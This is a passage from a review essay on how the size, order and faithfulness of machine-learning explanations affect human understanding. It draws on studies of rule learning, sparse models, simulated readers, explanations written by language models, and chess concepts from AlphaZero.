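| Merging | Yes | Quick sort | 17.5% to 23.8% | 7 to 13 of 20 |
| Merging | No | Merge sort | 2.5% to 10.0% | 2 to 9 of 20 |
| Sorting | Yes | Dictionary sort | 5.0% to 13.8% | 4 to 10 of 20 |
| Sorting | No | Insertion sort | 18.4% to 24.3% | 7 to 18 of 19 |

The increases in the last column were significant in every group except the one that used dictionary sort. But practice had four problems and the test had eight, so people had twice as many chances to use a strategy during the test. Someone with a 10 percent chance of using merge sort on each problem would have a 34 percent chance of using it at least once during practice and a 57 percent chance during the test. Ai and colleagues also checked other strategies and presented the most distinctive results,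 which makes chance findings more likely.

There is little sign that learning merging led people to quick sort. People who learned sorting first and saw explanations used quick sort on 24.4 percent of test problems, slightly more than the group in the table. It was also already common during practice in every group.

Merge sort is a better candidate, since it rose from 2 of 80 answers to 16 of 160 in the group that learned merging first without explanations. These people had just learned merging, the main step of merge sort, so they were extending a lesson more than rediscovering an algorithm, though that is still an achievement for people with no programming background. Merge sort was rare among people who learned merging first with explanations (4 of 160 answers). With the explanation and no-explanation groups combined, it made up 20 of 320 answers when merging came first and 12 of 312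 when sorting came first.

Between 20 and 36 percent of test answers in each group matched none of the algorithms. A match doesn't show that a person had a plan, and Ai and colleagues say they cannot tell whether anyone explicitly formulated merge sort or quick sort.

The score also doesn't show whether people became more efficient, because it depends only on the final order. Someone who weighed every possible pair could still get full marks. In the group where merge sort became more common, answers that used it did not score significantly higher than other answers.

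### The same examples in two orders

In 2023, psychologists at the University of Edinburgh ran four experiments with a total of 570 people and found a clearer effect in the first two. Participants watched a "magic egg" with stripes and spots touch a stick made of segments and change its length. The new length was the old length times the number of stripes, minus the number of spots, so an egg with two stripes and one spot turned a three-segment stick into a five-segment one.

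One group began with three examples in which only the stripes mattered, then saw three that also involved spots. Another group saw the same two sets in the opposite order. After each set, people wrote down their best guess at the rule and predicted what eight new eggs would do. The earlier examples stayed on the screen, so both groups ended with the same evidence in front of them.

By then, 38 percent of the people who had started with stripes alone described the full rule, compared with 6 percent of the others. The stripes-first group's predictions for new eggs matched the rule 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the others and 6 percent for guessing. Memory of recent lessons can't easily explain this difference, because nobody had to remember the examples and the group that did worse had seen the simple ones most recently.

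People's written guesses suggest how the harder examples misled those who saw them first. In that group, 89 percent of the first guesses were complicated, often with a separate case for each example. One person wrote that the stick shrinks if there are more stripes than dots, stays the same if the numbers are equal and grows if there are more dots. After seeing the simple examples, half of the people with complicated guesses kept them or made them more elaborate. We would expect this if people hold one or a few candidate rules and revise them a little at a time.

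Even with the helpful order, only 40 percent of people worked out from the first three examples that one feature multiplies the length. Of those who did, 79 percent went on to find the full rule. The first step was the main obstacle, and a teacher who moves on before people have understood that step will probably lose most of the benefit of teaching it first.

The Edinburgh researchers explain these results with a model that stores a useful partial rule and treats it as a single building block. This model predicted people's answers better than one based on Goodman and colleagues' work, which has to build every rule from the original pieces. Once the second model has all six examples, it is likely to find the full rule whichever order they came in, so it couldn't reproduce the difference between the groups.

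The researchers then tried to use order to steer people towards a different rule. They replaced the later examples with eggs that always had one stripe, which left two equally good formulas:

$$(\text{stripes} \times \text{length}) - \text{spots} \qquad \text{stripes} \times (\text{length} - \text{spots})$$

If people store what they learn first, those who start with multiplication should favour the left-hand formula, and those who start with subtraction should favour the right-hand one. The results fit the first prediction well. About a quarter of the people who started with multiplication gave the left-hand formula, and only one person gave the right-hand one.

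The second prediction mostly failed. When subtraction came first, fewer people gave the left-hand formula (9 percent, compared with 25 percent in the group tested alongside them), but only five people gave the right-hand one. The researchers suspect that people prefer to add or subtract whole pieces and avoid nesting one inside another. People could also scroll back and start from whichever examples they liked. A teacher can make a rule easier or harder to find by changing the order, but these results give less reason to think order alone decides which rule people end up with.

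### Choosing examples for people with limited memory

A teacher also has to decide which examples to use within each lesson. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) had a program choose 20 lines to teach people to tell "short" lines from "long" ones. The categories overlapped near the boundary, so even a perfect learner would have been wrong on 21.6 percent of the test items.

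The program based its choices on a model of a learner who compares each new line with remembered ones:

$$P(\text{long}) = \frac{S_{\text{long}}^{\gamma}}{S_{\text{long}}^{\gamma} + S_{\text{short}}^{\gamma}}$$

$S_{\text{long}}$ is the new line's total similarity to the remembered long lines, plus a constant for irrelevant memories, and $S_{\text{short}}$ is the same for short lines. A low $\gamma$ represents a learner who consults only a few memories. Patil and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 4.8 by fitting the model to earlier data from people, and used 48 for a learner with almost unlimited capacity. If $S_{\text{long}}$ is 10 percent higher than $S_{\text{short}}$, the learner answers "long" 61 percent of the time when $\gamma$ is 4.8 and 99 percent when it is 48.

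The two learners therefore need different examples. The table gives the model's expected error on the test:

| Training lines | Limited capacity | High capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Lines spread out on both sides | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Random lines | 33.2% | 26.2% |
| Two clusters next to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |

A high-capacity learner can work out the boundary equally well from all three chosen sets. A low-capacity learner gets confused when the short and long examples are almost the same length, because a few memories from the wrong category can change its decision.

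When 600 people each learned from one of these four sets, the results matched the limited model's predictions. People did best with the distant clusters or the spread-out lines, with no significant difference between the two. They did worst with the clusters next to the boundary, even though 97 percent could tell which of two such lines was longer when they saw them side by side. The high-capacity model had predicted that people would do better with these clusters than with random lines.

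A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, objected that it lacked the comparisons needed to call such tidied-up examples the best strategy for people. The program could choose only examples whose labels agreed with the true boundary, so it could not recommend ambiguous ones. The random set did contain ambiguous examples, which may be partly why people learned less from it. The objection doesn't affect the comparison between near and distant clusters, since both had consistent labels. That comparison shows that examples ideal for a learner with a large memory can be bad for people.

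Each person in this experiment saw the training lines in random order, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether clear cases should come first. Patil and colleagues suggest that the best teacher may start with easy examples and move on to harder ones. An earlier experiment compared human teachers' choices with two theories of teaching, and its results suggest that people teach in this order without being told to.

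Machine-chosen examples can also help people learn logical rules. Håvardstun and colleagues (2023), in *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed About the Irrelevant Features*, used a program that looks for simple examples that still convey a Boolean rule accurately. People identified the rules more successfully from these than from random examples. The researchers also explored what happens when people know which features matter, which should make the rule much easier to find. There are 65,536 ways to divide the combinations of four yes-or-no features into two classes, but only 16 if a person knows which two features matter.

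## How can a learning system keep its explanations small, and what is lost?

A teacher can choose good examples and put them in a helpful order, but the rule may still be too long to remember or apply. A learning program can try to avoid producing such a rule by considering only small rules, penalizing size, or estimating how hard each candidate would be for people to use. All these methods depend on a measure of size, which may not match what readers find difficult.

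### Limits set in advance

The simplest method is to leave long rules out of the hypothesis space. Metagol's templates fix the form of each clause, and Michie's CDL-1 accepted only linear series of tests. A designer can also cap the number of clauses.

If no correct rule fits within the limit, the learner must return either no rule or one that makes mistakes. A learner given only *father* and *mother* needs four clauses to define *grandparent* in the form shown earlier. With a limit of two clauses, its definition can cover at most two of the four kinds of grandparent. Three clauses are enough if the learner can invent *parent*.

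A size limit can also push complexity into parts of an explanation that it doesn't cover. MIPlain kept its clauses to two conditions by adding four predicates that were no use to a reader. Shapiro's trees stayed short, but their attributes became harder to follow.

*Bayesian rule sets for interpretable classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2016) replaces the fixed limit with a preference. Its models consist of a few short rules and classify a case as positive if at least one rule applies. The user sets starting probabilities that favour models of a certain size and shape, much as Goodman's model of human learners favours short rules, but strong evidence in the data can outweigh them.

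### Making size a cost

Another option is to give every part of a model a price. In 2019, Xiyang Hu, Cynthia Rudin and Margo Seltzer published an algorithm for optimal sparse trees, which minimises

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each leaf. Each new question turns one leaf into two, so it has to lower the error rate by at least $\lambda$ to be worth adding. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 training cases, the question has to correct at least ten of them. ID3 chooses one question at a time and can miss a smaller tree that is just as accurate. The 2019 algorithm searches the whole space of trees, ruling out large parts that provably don't contain the best one. It is guaranteed to find the best tree for a given $\lambda$, but the designer still has to choose $\lambda$.

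Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, put a price on several properties at once. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. The program first finds combinations of conditions that are common in the data, then looks for the set of rules $R$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{7}\lambda_i f_i(R)$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ set the importance of seven terms. In the table, $M$ is the number of candidate combinations, $L$ is the number of conditions in the longest one, and $N$ is the number of cases in the data.

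| Term | Definition | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $M$ − number of rules | Few rules |
| $f_2$ | $LM$ − total number of conditions | Short rules |
| $f_3$ | $NM^2$ − overlaps between rules for the same class | Rules that apply to different cases |
| $f_4$ | $NM^2$ − overlaps between rules for different classes | Rules that don't contradict each other |
| $f_5$ | Number of classes with at least one rule | A description of every class |
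| $f_6$ | $NM$ − number of cases that rules classify wrongly | Few mistakes |
| $f_7$ | Number of cases that at least one rule classifies correctly | Wide coverage |

Suppose that a set of rules gains 1 point for each case it classifies correctly and loses 5 points for each rule, 2 for each condition, 1 for each misclassified case, and 1 for each case where rules overlap. A new rule with three conditions correctly classifies 40 cases that no other rule gets right, misclassifies 5, and overlaps with other rules on 10. It changes the score by 40 − 5 − 10 − 5 − 6 = +14, so it is worth adding. A rule with the same errors and overlap, but six conditions and only 25 newly correct cases, would change the score by 25 − 5 − 10 − 5 − 12 = −7, so it is not worth adding.

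Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best accuracy on a separate part of the data, but considered only settings that produced at most 15 rules averaging at most 10 conditions each. The penalties therefore still depended on limits the researchers had picked.

The search algorithm guarantees an expected score of at least about two fifths of the maximum. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because most of the terms in the score start from a large constant. With equal weights, 1,000 cases, 100 candidate combinations of up to three conditions, and two classes, a set with no rules would get more than 99.9 percent of the maximum. The results on real data are better evidence that the method works.

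One dataset held records of about 150,000 patients, each with one of six diseases. With all seven terms, the program produced 12 rules averaging 3.17 conditions each. Without the two terms that penalize size, it produced 14 rules averaging 6.88 conditions each, and accuracy rose from 61.2 to 63.6 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. The size penalties had therefore removed about 18 percent of the improvement over guessing.

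The short rules also overlapped more than the long ones, presumably because a rule with fewer conditions applies to more patients. When rules for two diseases apply to the same patient, the decision set uses the rule that performed best on the training data, but the reader can't tell which one that is from the rules alone.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested their rules on 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. The study compared a decision set with a decision list, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. Students with the set answered 97 percent of true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 82 percent for those with the list. When students had to describe all the patients with a given disease, 81 percent of the descriptions based on the set were correct, compared with 17 percent of those based on the list.

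The set had 12 rules and the list had 11, so this doesn't show that smaller models are easier to use. The main difference was that each rule in the list applied only if the earlier ones failed, while the rules in the set were independent. Someone using a list to diagnose one patient can forget each rule once it fails, as with Shapiro's chess questions. But someone using it to describe all patients with depression has to include every earlier rule that must fail first. For that task, independent rules have a large advantage even when there are just as many of them.

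### Estimating the reader's load

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) tried to measure the mental load of chart-based explanations. It started with generalised additive models (GAMs), which predict by adding up the effects of separate features. In a model of house prices, one curve might show how the price changes with the number of rooms.

The COGAM program simplifies such a model by smoothing some curves, replacing others with straight lines and dropping the least informative features. The designer can show a straight-line effect as a single bar, which takes less space than a chart. The program produces many versions, and the designer chooses among them by comparing accuracy with this estimate of load:

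$$\text{load} \propto C + \alpha L + \beta B$$

$C$ is the total number of pieces when the curves are split at their peaks and troughs, so a curve with one peak and one trough has three. $L$ is the number of straight lines shown on their own charts, and $B$ is the number of bars.

To set the weights, the researchers timed 305 people as each studied one of 27 versions for a memory test. They report weights of 1.83 for a straight line and 0.686 for a bar, where a piece of a curve counts as 1. But the bar's weight seems to be relative to a straight line, and their regression gives about 1.2 relative to a piece of a curve.

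The weight for each piece of a curve has a more serious problem, because COGAM's own reading times don't support it. When the regression accounted for the number of curves separately, more pieces went with slightly *shorter* reading times. The number of pieces per curve hardly varied, so the study couldn't measure their effect properly. The formula still counts a smoother curve as easier to read, which may be true. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) also treats the number of peaks and troughs as a possible source of complexity.

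Abdul and colleagues then gave people one of three explanations of a model of Boston house prices: a sparse linear model with only bars, a full GAM, or a COGAM mixture of bars and curves. The mixture they chose was nearly as accurate as the GAM and had nearly as low an estimated load as the bars, so the test favoured COGAM. Each group had 120 to 131 people, all of whom had passed a chart-reading test that most applicants failed.

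People read the bars and the mixture faster than the full GAM, and remembered them better. When they saw the explanation again and were asked how much the price would change if one feature changed, they answered most accurately with the full GAM, followed by the mixture and then the bars. One participant who used the mixture complained that the multipliers meant "doing a large portion of the math". The GAM's curves take longer to learn, but a reader can look up the answer on them.

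The simplest explanation was among the easiest to memorise and the worst for answering this kind of question. A penalty based on reading time would still favour it. The designer needs to know what people will have to do with the explanation and whether they will work from memory.

### How many examples should an explanation show?

Some programs explain a class by showing prototypes, or typical examples, and the designer has to decide how many to show. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, describe choosing this number as an open problem for data in tables. The most accurate methods produce many prototypes to cover the variety within each class. Other methods use a fixed number per class, but the total can still be large, since five prototypes for each of ten classes makes 50.

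They call for trials that measure how the size of an explanation affects accuracy and response time, hoping to find a limit like Miller's seven plus or minus two. A single number seems unlikely to work because prototypes vary so much. One might be a complete row with 500 columns, while another might require only that a property is at least 250 square metres, is within two kilometres of the centre and was built since 2020.

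Karolczak and Stefanowski favour small combinations like this one, which a reader can remember as "luxury property". For people who recognise the concept, it is a single chunk, just as *parent* is. Their paper argues for building programs that find such combinations, but it includes no new experiment. The choice of prototypes also matters, not just their number. Patil and colleagues found that people learn more from some sets of examples than from others of the same size.

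### Testing explanations on simulated readers

A designer can test candidate models on people instead of relying on a formula for size. In 2018, Isaac Lage and others made such tests part of the learning process. Their algorithm started with accurate models and searched for ones that people could use quickly, with as few human trials as possible. The results suggested that the best simple measure of size varies between datasets, which is a reason to be wary of using the same size penalty for all of them.

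Simulated readers would be cheaper than real ones. For *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first listened to 20 students think aloud as they predicted an AI's classifications from five attributes, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Depending on the session, the students saw no explanation, scores for how much each attribute mattered, or scores that also showed which way each attribute pushed the decision.

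The researchers turned the students' strategies into small programs. One adds up the signed scores. Others compare the new case with remembered ones, often using only some of the attributes. A remembered case has the weight

$$e^{-\alpha d}\, t^{-0.5}$$

where $d$ is its difference from the new case, $t$ is the time since the person saw it, and $\alpha$ sets how much differences matter. A case that the person saw four times as long ago therefore counts half as much, and the simulated reader eventually forgets it altogether.

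Rawshan and colleagues fitted these programs to the answers of 335 online participants. The average accuracy of the simulated readers correlated almost perfectly with that of the participants (r = 0.988). However, the comparison seems to cover only five combinations of explanation and test, and the simulated readers' settings and mix of strategies came from the same participants. The result shows that CoAX can reproduce the differences between these conditions, but it is weak evidence that CoAX can predict results for a new design.

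CoAX matched individual answers less closely. The table compares it with the best of three standard machine-learning models. The percentages, calculated from the published scores, are the average probability each model gave to a person's actual answer, where a coin toss would score 50. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) also penalises models with more adjustable settings, and lower is better.

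| What people saw | CoAX, probability | Best alternative, probability | CoAX, BIC | Best alternative, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 56% | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance scores | 68% | 55% | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Signed scores | 73% | 65% | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX assigned higher probabilities in every condition. After the penalty for extra settings, its advantage was small in two conditions, and it did worse with signed scores.

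The researchers also used CoAX to predict how well people would do when shown between one and nine attributes. As the number grew, simulated readers did worse without explanations but better with signed scores. The prediction about signed scores is doubtful, because adding up nine scores is no harder than adding up three in CoAX, while limited working memory might make the longer sum harder for people. Rawshan and colleagues present these results as hypotheses and say that designers still need trials with people. They haven't yet extended CoAX to rules, so designers can't use it to decide how long a rule should be.

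### When people find longer rules more convincing

The methods so far are based on the assumption that the smaller of two equally accurate explanations is better. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, dispute this for plausibility, which is how likely people are to accept a model. They distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility as Muggleton and colleagues measured it.

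In an earlier study, people rated two rules about cities very differently, though both are easy to apply. They gave high ratings to the rule that quality of life is high in cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics, and low ratings to the rule that it is high in cities with at least one music recording and at least 22 companies in the database.

Fürnkranz and colleagues generated pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. Each pair contained a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. Crowd workers rated which was more plausible on a five-point scale. The whole project collected about 3,000 judgements from 390 people. The researchers found no general preference for short rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in two of the four domains.

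The researchers suggest that the conjunction fallacy may contribute to this. People sometimes judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, which is impossible. Similarly, an extra condition may make a rule sound better supported even when it adds nothing.

These results don't show that people understand longer rules better. The participants never applied the rules and were told they didn't need to check whether the rules were correct. The researchers chose topics so that people would have to rely on common sense. They also treated every judgement as a separate data point, although people typically gave several, so the evidence for a preference may be weaker than it appears.

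The results are compatible with the finding that longer rules take more time to use. Someone can find a long rule more convincing and also make more mistakes with it. Preference is separate from both, since people may choose an explanation because it is quick to read or nicely presented. In the experiments with photographs of food, people preferred the explanations that left them more vulnerable to the AI's errors.

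If users have to accept a rule before they will use it, cutting the rule to the minimum may be a mistake. But adding conditions just to persuade users would be risky, because they could make a wrong rule more persuasive too. Respecting what experts already know is a safer way to gain acceptance. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which experts were more willing to accept rules that never used a property as evidence against the class it usually indicates. A learning program can enforce this constraint without making the rules longer.

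### Short summaries of complicated models

A short explanation is also harmful if it misrepresents the model. In 2013, Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender that varied in soundness (how truthfully they described the system) and completeness (how much of it they described). People understood the system better when the explanations were more complete. Very unsound explanations made the task more mentally demanding and reduced people's trust. With so few people in each group, these results only suggest that oversimplifying an explanation can increase the mental effort it was meant to reduce.

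The danger is greatest when a program summarises a model that it can't describe exactly. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) points out that such summaries only approximate the model, and that different programs can explain the same prediction differently. Fidelity is usually measured as the share of cases in which the summary and the model agree, which doesn't show where they disagree. Suppose a bank's model uses a special rule for self-employed applicants, who make up 5 percent of the total. A summary that leaves out this rule could match 95 percent of the model's decisions and be wrong about every self-employed applicant.

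Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) try to reduce this problem by giving several compact decision sets, each for a clearly defined group of cases. They optimise fidelity and readability together. This can make a special rule visible again, but it makes the summary longer.

Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that it is better to avoid complicated models for important decisions. A small model doesn't need to be summarised, so the problem of keeping a summary faithful to the model disappears. Rudin argues that a simple model can also be accurate, because a dataset often allows many different models that are about equally accurate, and a large group of such models is likely to include a simple one.

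A well-known set of three rules predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used.

The sources disagree about how often a system can keep its explanations small without losing accuracy. *Hybrid Predictive Model* says that, more often than not, every interpretable alternative is less accurate. In the experiments by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, the decision sets scored below the best model by 1.5 points for bail decisions, 2.1 for school results and 3.6 for medical diagnosis. The best model for diagnosis was also a set of rules, but it had 38 rules with almost ten conditions each.

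Abdul and colleagues found that the trade-off between accuracy and load depended on the data. On two of their four datasets, some mixtures were about as accurate as the full GAM, with an estimated load about as low as the sparse linear model's. On the third, accuracy rose only as the load increased. On the fourth, which covered house prices in Ames, Iowa, the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the full GAM.

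Rudin's argument also leaves some difficulties for the reader and the people affected:

- Two models can be equally accurate without making the same decisions. If each is right 70 percent of the time, they can disagree on up to 60 percent of yes-or-no cases. Replacing one with the other may therefore change who suffers from its mistakes.
- A small, accurate model can still make no sense to its readers, as Shapiro's unstructured trees did.
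- A small tree doesn't always give the shortest reason for a decision. Suppose that a tree first asks whether an applicant rents a home, and on both branches refuses people with unpaid debts. The path for a refused tenant mentions renting, although the debts alone guarantee the refusal. *No silver bullet* therefore asks for explanations from which nobody can remove a feature without losing that guarantee.

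The argument works best for tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or number of offences. An image has no such columns, so a short rule about individual pixels would be of little use.

### A short account first, with detail on request

With layered explanations, the program starts with a brief account and provides more detail if the reader asks, so one length doesn't have to suit every reader and task. In the chart experiment, for example, people could have started with the bars and opened a curve when they needed to know what would happen if a feature changed.

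Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, recommend layered explanations after interviewing six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. They also observed the nursing staff at work and noted that people often stopped reading long texts after the first sentence. One expert described having "30 plots slapped down" and no longer wanting to deal with them. These are good reasons to try layers, but Meske and colleagues only made mock-ups of their designs and didn't test them on users. Karolczak and Stefanowski also recommend showing prototypes first and details about features later, but they didn't test this order either.

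In a 2019 study by Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker, people used a program that judged the emotion in their writing. They expected a version with more detailed feedback to work better, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the details distracted them and undermined the simple ideas they had formed about how the program worked. This is indirect evidence for starting with a simple explanation, but it doesn't show that people will open the details when they need them. Buçinca's experiments suggest that people may not study an explanation if they can just accept the AI's recommendation.

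Many readers may read only the first layer of an explanation. Springer and Whittaker thought that simpler feedback might help partly because it hides some of the system's errors at first. Hiding errors may suit someone learning to use a harmless program, but it is a bad idea for someone whose job is to catch a system's mistakes.

Meske and colleagues propose that a short explanation may leave out minor factors. This makes it less complete, but it remains faithful as long as everything it states is true of the model. It should never give a reason that the model didn't use, however much that would help the reader. They also say that an explanation should omit less when the stakes are higher.

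Under this test, a bank could tell an applicant that unpaid debts were the main reason for a refusal and leave the smaller factors for the next layer. It couldn't blame the applicant's income if income had played no part. Warnings also belong in the first layer. In the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the notes about unusual apartments could hardly have helped if people had to click to find them.

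## Do the same limits apply to neural networks and language models?

A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can write explanations of several lengths in seconds, but it is less clear whether people learn from them. In a 2025 trial, Muggleton and colleagues had language models translate a learned logic program into plain English, then tested what people could do after reading the result. The program was exact, so the only new element was that a language model wrote the explanation. A neural network is harder to explain because it has no short rule to translate.

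### A lesson in finding faults

The trial taught people to choose informative tests. They saw diagrams of circuits in which batteries feed a bulb through a series of gates, exactly one of which is faulty. Each test supplies extra power at a labelled point. If the bulb lights, the fault is before that point; otherwise, it is somewhere else. The best first test splits the gates that might be faulty as evenly as possible.

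An ILP system called Hopper learned this strategy in five stages, each from a single circuit. The first program determines whether all of a gate's power reaches the bulb through a given point. The later ones use it to split the gates into two groups, count the groups, compare the splits and pick a test. Two small language models specialised in code then paraphrased the programs. A larger model, DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, merged the paraphrases into one explanation, and three models scored the results. The researchers read the top-scoring quarter and chose from it, putting correctness ahead of the scores.

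They analysed 144 people: 40 self-learners, 62 who read the generated explanations and 42 who read short ones by experts. Everyone went through three practice lessons with feedback, then answered five questions in each of three domains: the circuits, water pipes with a single clog, and finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works in all three, so the last two domains tested whether people could transfer it.

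People's scores depended on how much information their chosen test would provide:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of suspects in the smaller group, and the researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test scored 1.

The preregistered comparison found no significant difference between the groups in any domain (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water and 0.41 for lists). This doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because with groups of 40 and 62 people, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference only if it was larger than half a standard deviation. The scoring was also lenient. With eight suspects, an even split scores 1, a split of three and five scores 0.95, and a split of two and six scores 0.81, so someone who picked a point near the middle by eye would have lost very little.

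### Did the short explanations work better?

The researchers then divided people by their performance on the first question, a subgroup analysis they had not planned in advance. Among the 56 who started well, those with the expert text did better on circuits than both self-learners (d = 1.08, or 1.08 standard deviations) and those with the generated text (d = 0.97). The generated text gave no advantage over self-learning (p = 0.75).

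These are large effects, but the evidence for them is weak. The three groups averaged fewer than 20 people each, and the adjusted p-values were 0.046 and 0.038. All the test questions came after the lessons, so the first answer may already reflect what people had learned from the explanations. Results in further subgroups don't form a clear pattern. With lists, the expert text helped good starters who read slowly, but with water it seemed to help those who read quickly, and only on the difficult questions.

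The expert text might work better because it is shorter and gives people less to remember. For the last lesson, it tells the reader in 38 words to note the sizes of the two groups for each test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The generated text gives the same advice in more than 300 words. It also introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", although the reader has no such tools and must do all of this in their head. Like MIPlain's extra predicates in the Island Game, these names add to what people have to remember without saving them any steps.

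The generated text for the second lesson has a different problem. Suppose a bulb needs power from two branches, one through gate 1, the test point and gate 3, and the other through gate 2. If the bulb lights when someone supplies power at the test point, gate 1 must be faulty, because a fault in gate 2 or gate 3 would have kept the bulb dark. A reader who follows the generated text will clear gate 3, which gets all its power from the test point, but will keep suspecting gate 2. The expert text correctly groups gates 2 and 3.

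The researchers had checked this text and considered it correct. The language model that wrote it had worked from a program with its original names, including *exclusively_powers*, and may have read that relation backwards, as some models did in Gentili's study. If so, we can't tell from the trial how much of the text's failure came from its length and how much from a wrong instruction.

### Language models as judges of explanations

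The three judges, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, scored the explanations for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They rated the pipeline's explanations above the hand-written templates from the earlier Island Game and fruit-sorting trials, and criticised the templates for lacking context and depth. Two of the six criteria, depth and level of detail, reward saying more, and none penalises the load on a reader's memory.

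Muggleton and colleagues conclude that such ratings don't predict what people learn. Their evidence is indirect, since nobody in the 2025 trial read the old templates, and the judges used the expert texts as model answers instead of competing entries. The scores for one bad explanation are stronger evidence. Its advice was to count the gates before and after each test point along one path, a method that fails when a circuit branches, yet the judges gave it 8, 6 and 9, presumably out of 10.

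The models in this trial date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. The closest test is in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, where Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers whether short posts came from a person on Reddit or from a language model. Each post came with a list of features to look for, written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.1, but no verdict. Across 21,263 decisions, people were right 51.3 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

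When a language model simulated a participant, it answered correctly 76.4 percent of the time. Shu and colleagues suspect that it could already recognise machine-written text. The explanations barely helped people, so a designer who tested them on simulated readers would have wrongly concluded that they were useful.

The researchers then trained a small predictor on the human decisions and used it to train Qwen 3.6, a language model with downloadable weights, to write explanations that lead people to the right answer. They tested the result on 1,277 new people, with these estimated accuracies:

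| Explanation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| From Qwen 3.6 without further training | 51.2% |
| After training on simulated decisions | 55.2% |
| After training on real human decisions | 63.8% |

Another version, trained on 18,891 human choices between pairs of explanations, did no better than the one trained on simulated decisions. This fits the earlier finding that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them.

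The improvement may not reflect much understanding, though. People could see the explanation during every decision, so they didn't have to learn anything lasting. When a post was machine-written, 81 percent of the explanations from the best version pointed to features that suggest a machine, compared with less than 40 percent for the other versions. Readers could have done better just by following the explanations' hints. Michie's criterion would require another test, in which the same people judge new posts without help.

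### When there is no short rule

Hopper's program is complete, so anyone who understands it knows everything the system will do. A language model's answer depends on billions of learned numbers, and any explanation short enough to read must leave out most of the calculation. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) write that explanations "can only ever partially capture" the full process.

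This makes a comprehension score harder to interpret. Suppose that people use an explanation to predict a model's yes-or-no answers. Let $f$ be the share of cases in which the explanation implies the model's actual answer, and $r$ the share in which readers apply the explanation correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent, the readers' accuracy is

$$fr + (1-f)(1-r)$$

The second term accounts for cases where two errors cancel out. Accuracy is 74 percent if $f$ is 0.9 and $r$ is 0.8, or if $f$ is 0.8 and $r$ is 0.9. In the first case the designer should make the explanation easier to use, and in the second they should make it more faithful. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by scoring each answer twice, once against the model's output and once against what the explanation implies.

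The formula for the size of the hypothesis space doesn't apply directly either. It requires the number of templates, predicates and clauses, and a neural network has none of these. One can train a decision tree or a set of rules to imitate the network and count the alternatives to that imitation, but the count doesn't describe the network itself. For an explanation in ordinary English, there is no standard list of the rules a reader might consider. The cost condition is also hard to apply to a task such as recognising good writing, because nobody has a benchmark program to compare the explanation with.

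The limits are on the reader's search and working memory, so they should apply whatever system the explanation describes. We lack a way to calculate in advance when an explanation will exceed them. Whether readers already have the concept may be a better guide than the explanation's size, as Popowski and colleagues found with ranking algorithms.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Teaching people a concept they don't have is harder. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with some of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Michie had a similar hope in the 1980s, when he searched for endgames that only a machine could teach.

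The researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected in a position with worse lines from the same search. They searched for a pattern of internal activity that was consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, throughout the selected line than in the worse ones, and that involved as few of the network's units as possible. Each pattern is a candidate concept, and positions in which it separates the good line from the bad one serve as examples.

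Schut and colleagues filtered the candidates by testing whether each one could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that picked the same move as the final program in fewer than 20 percent of a concept's example positions, then trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't account for the pattern better than human games did, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

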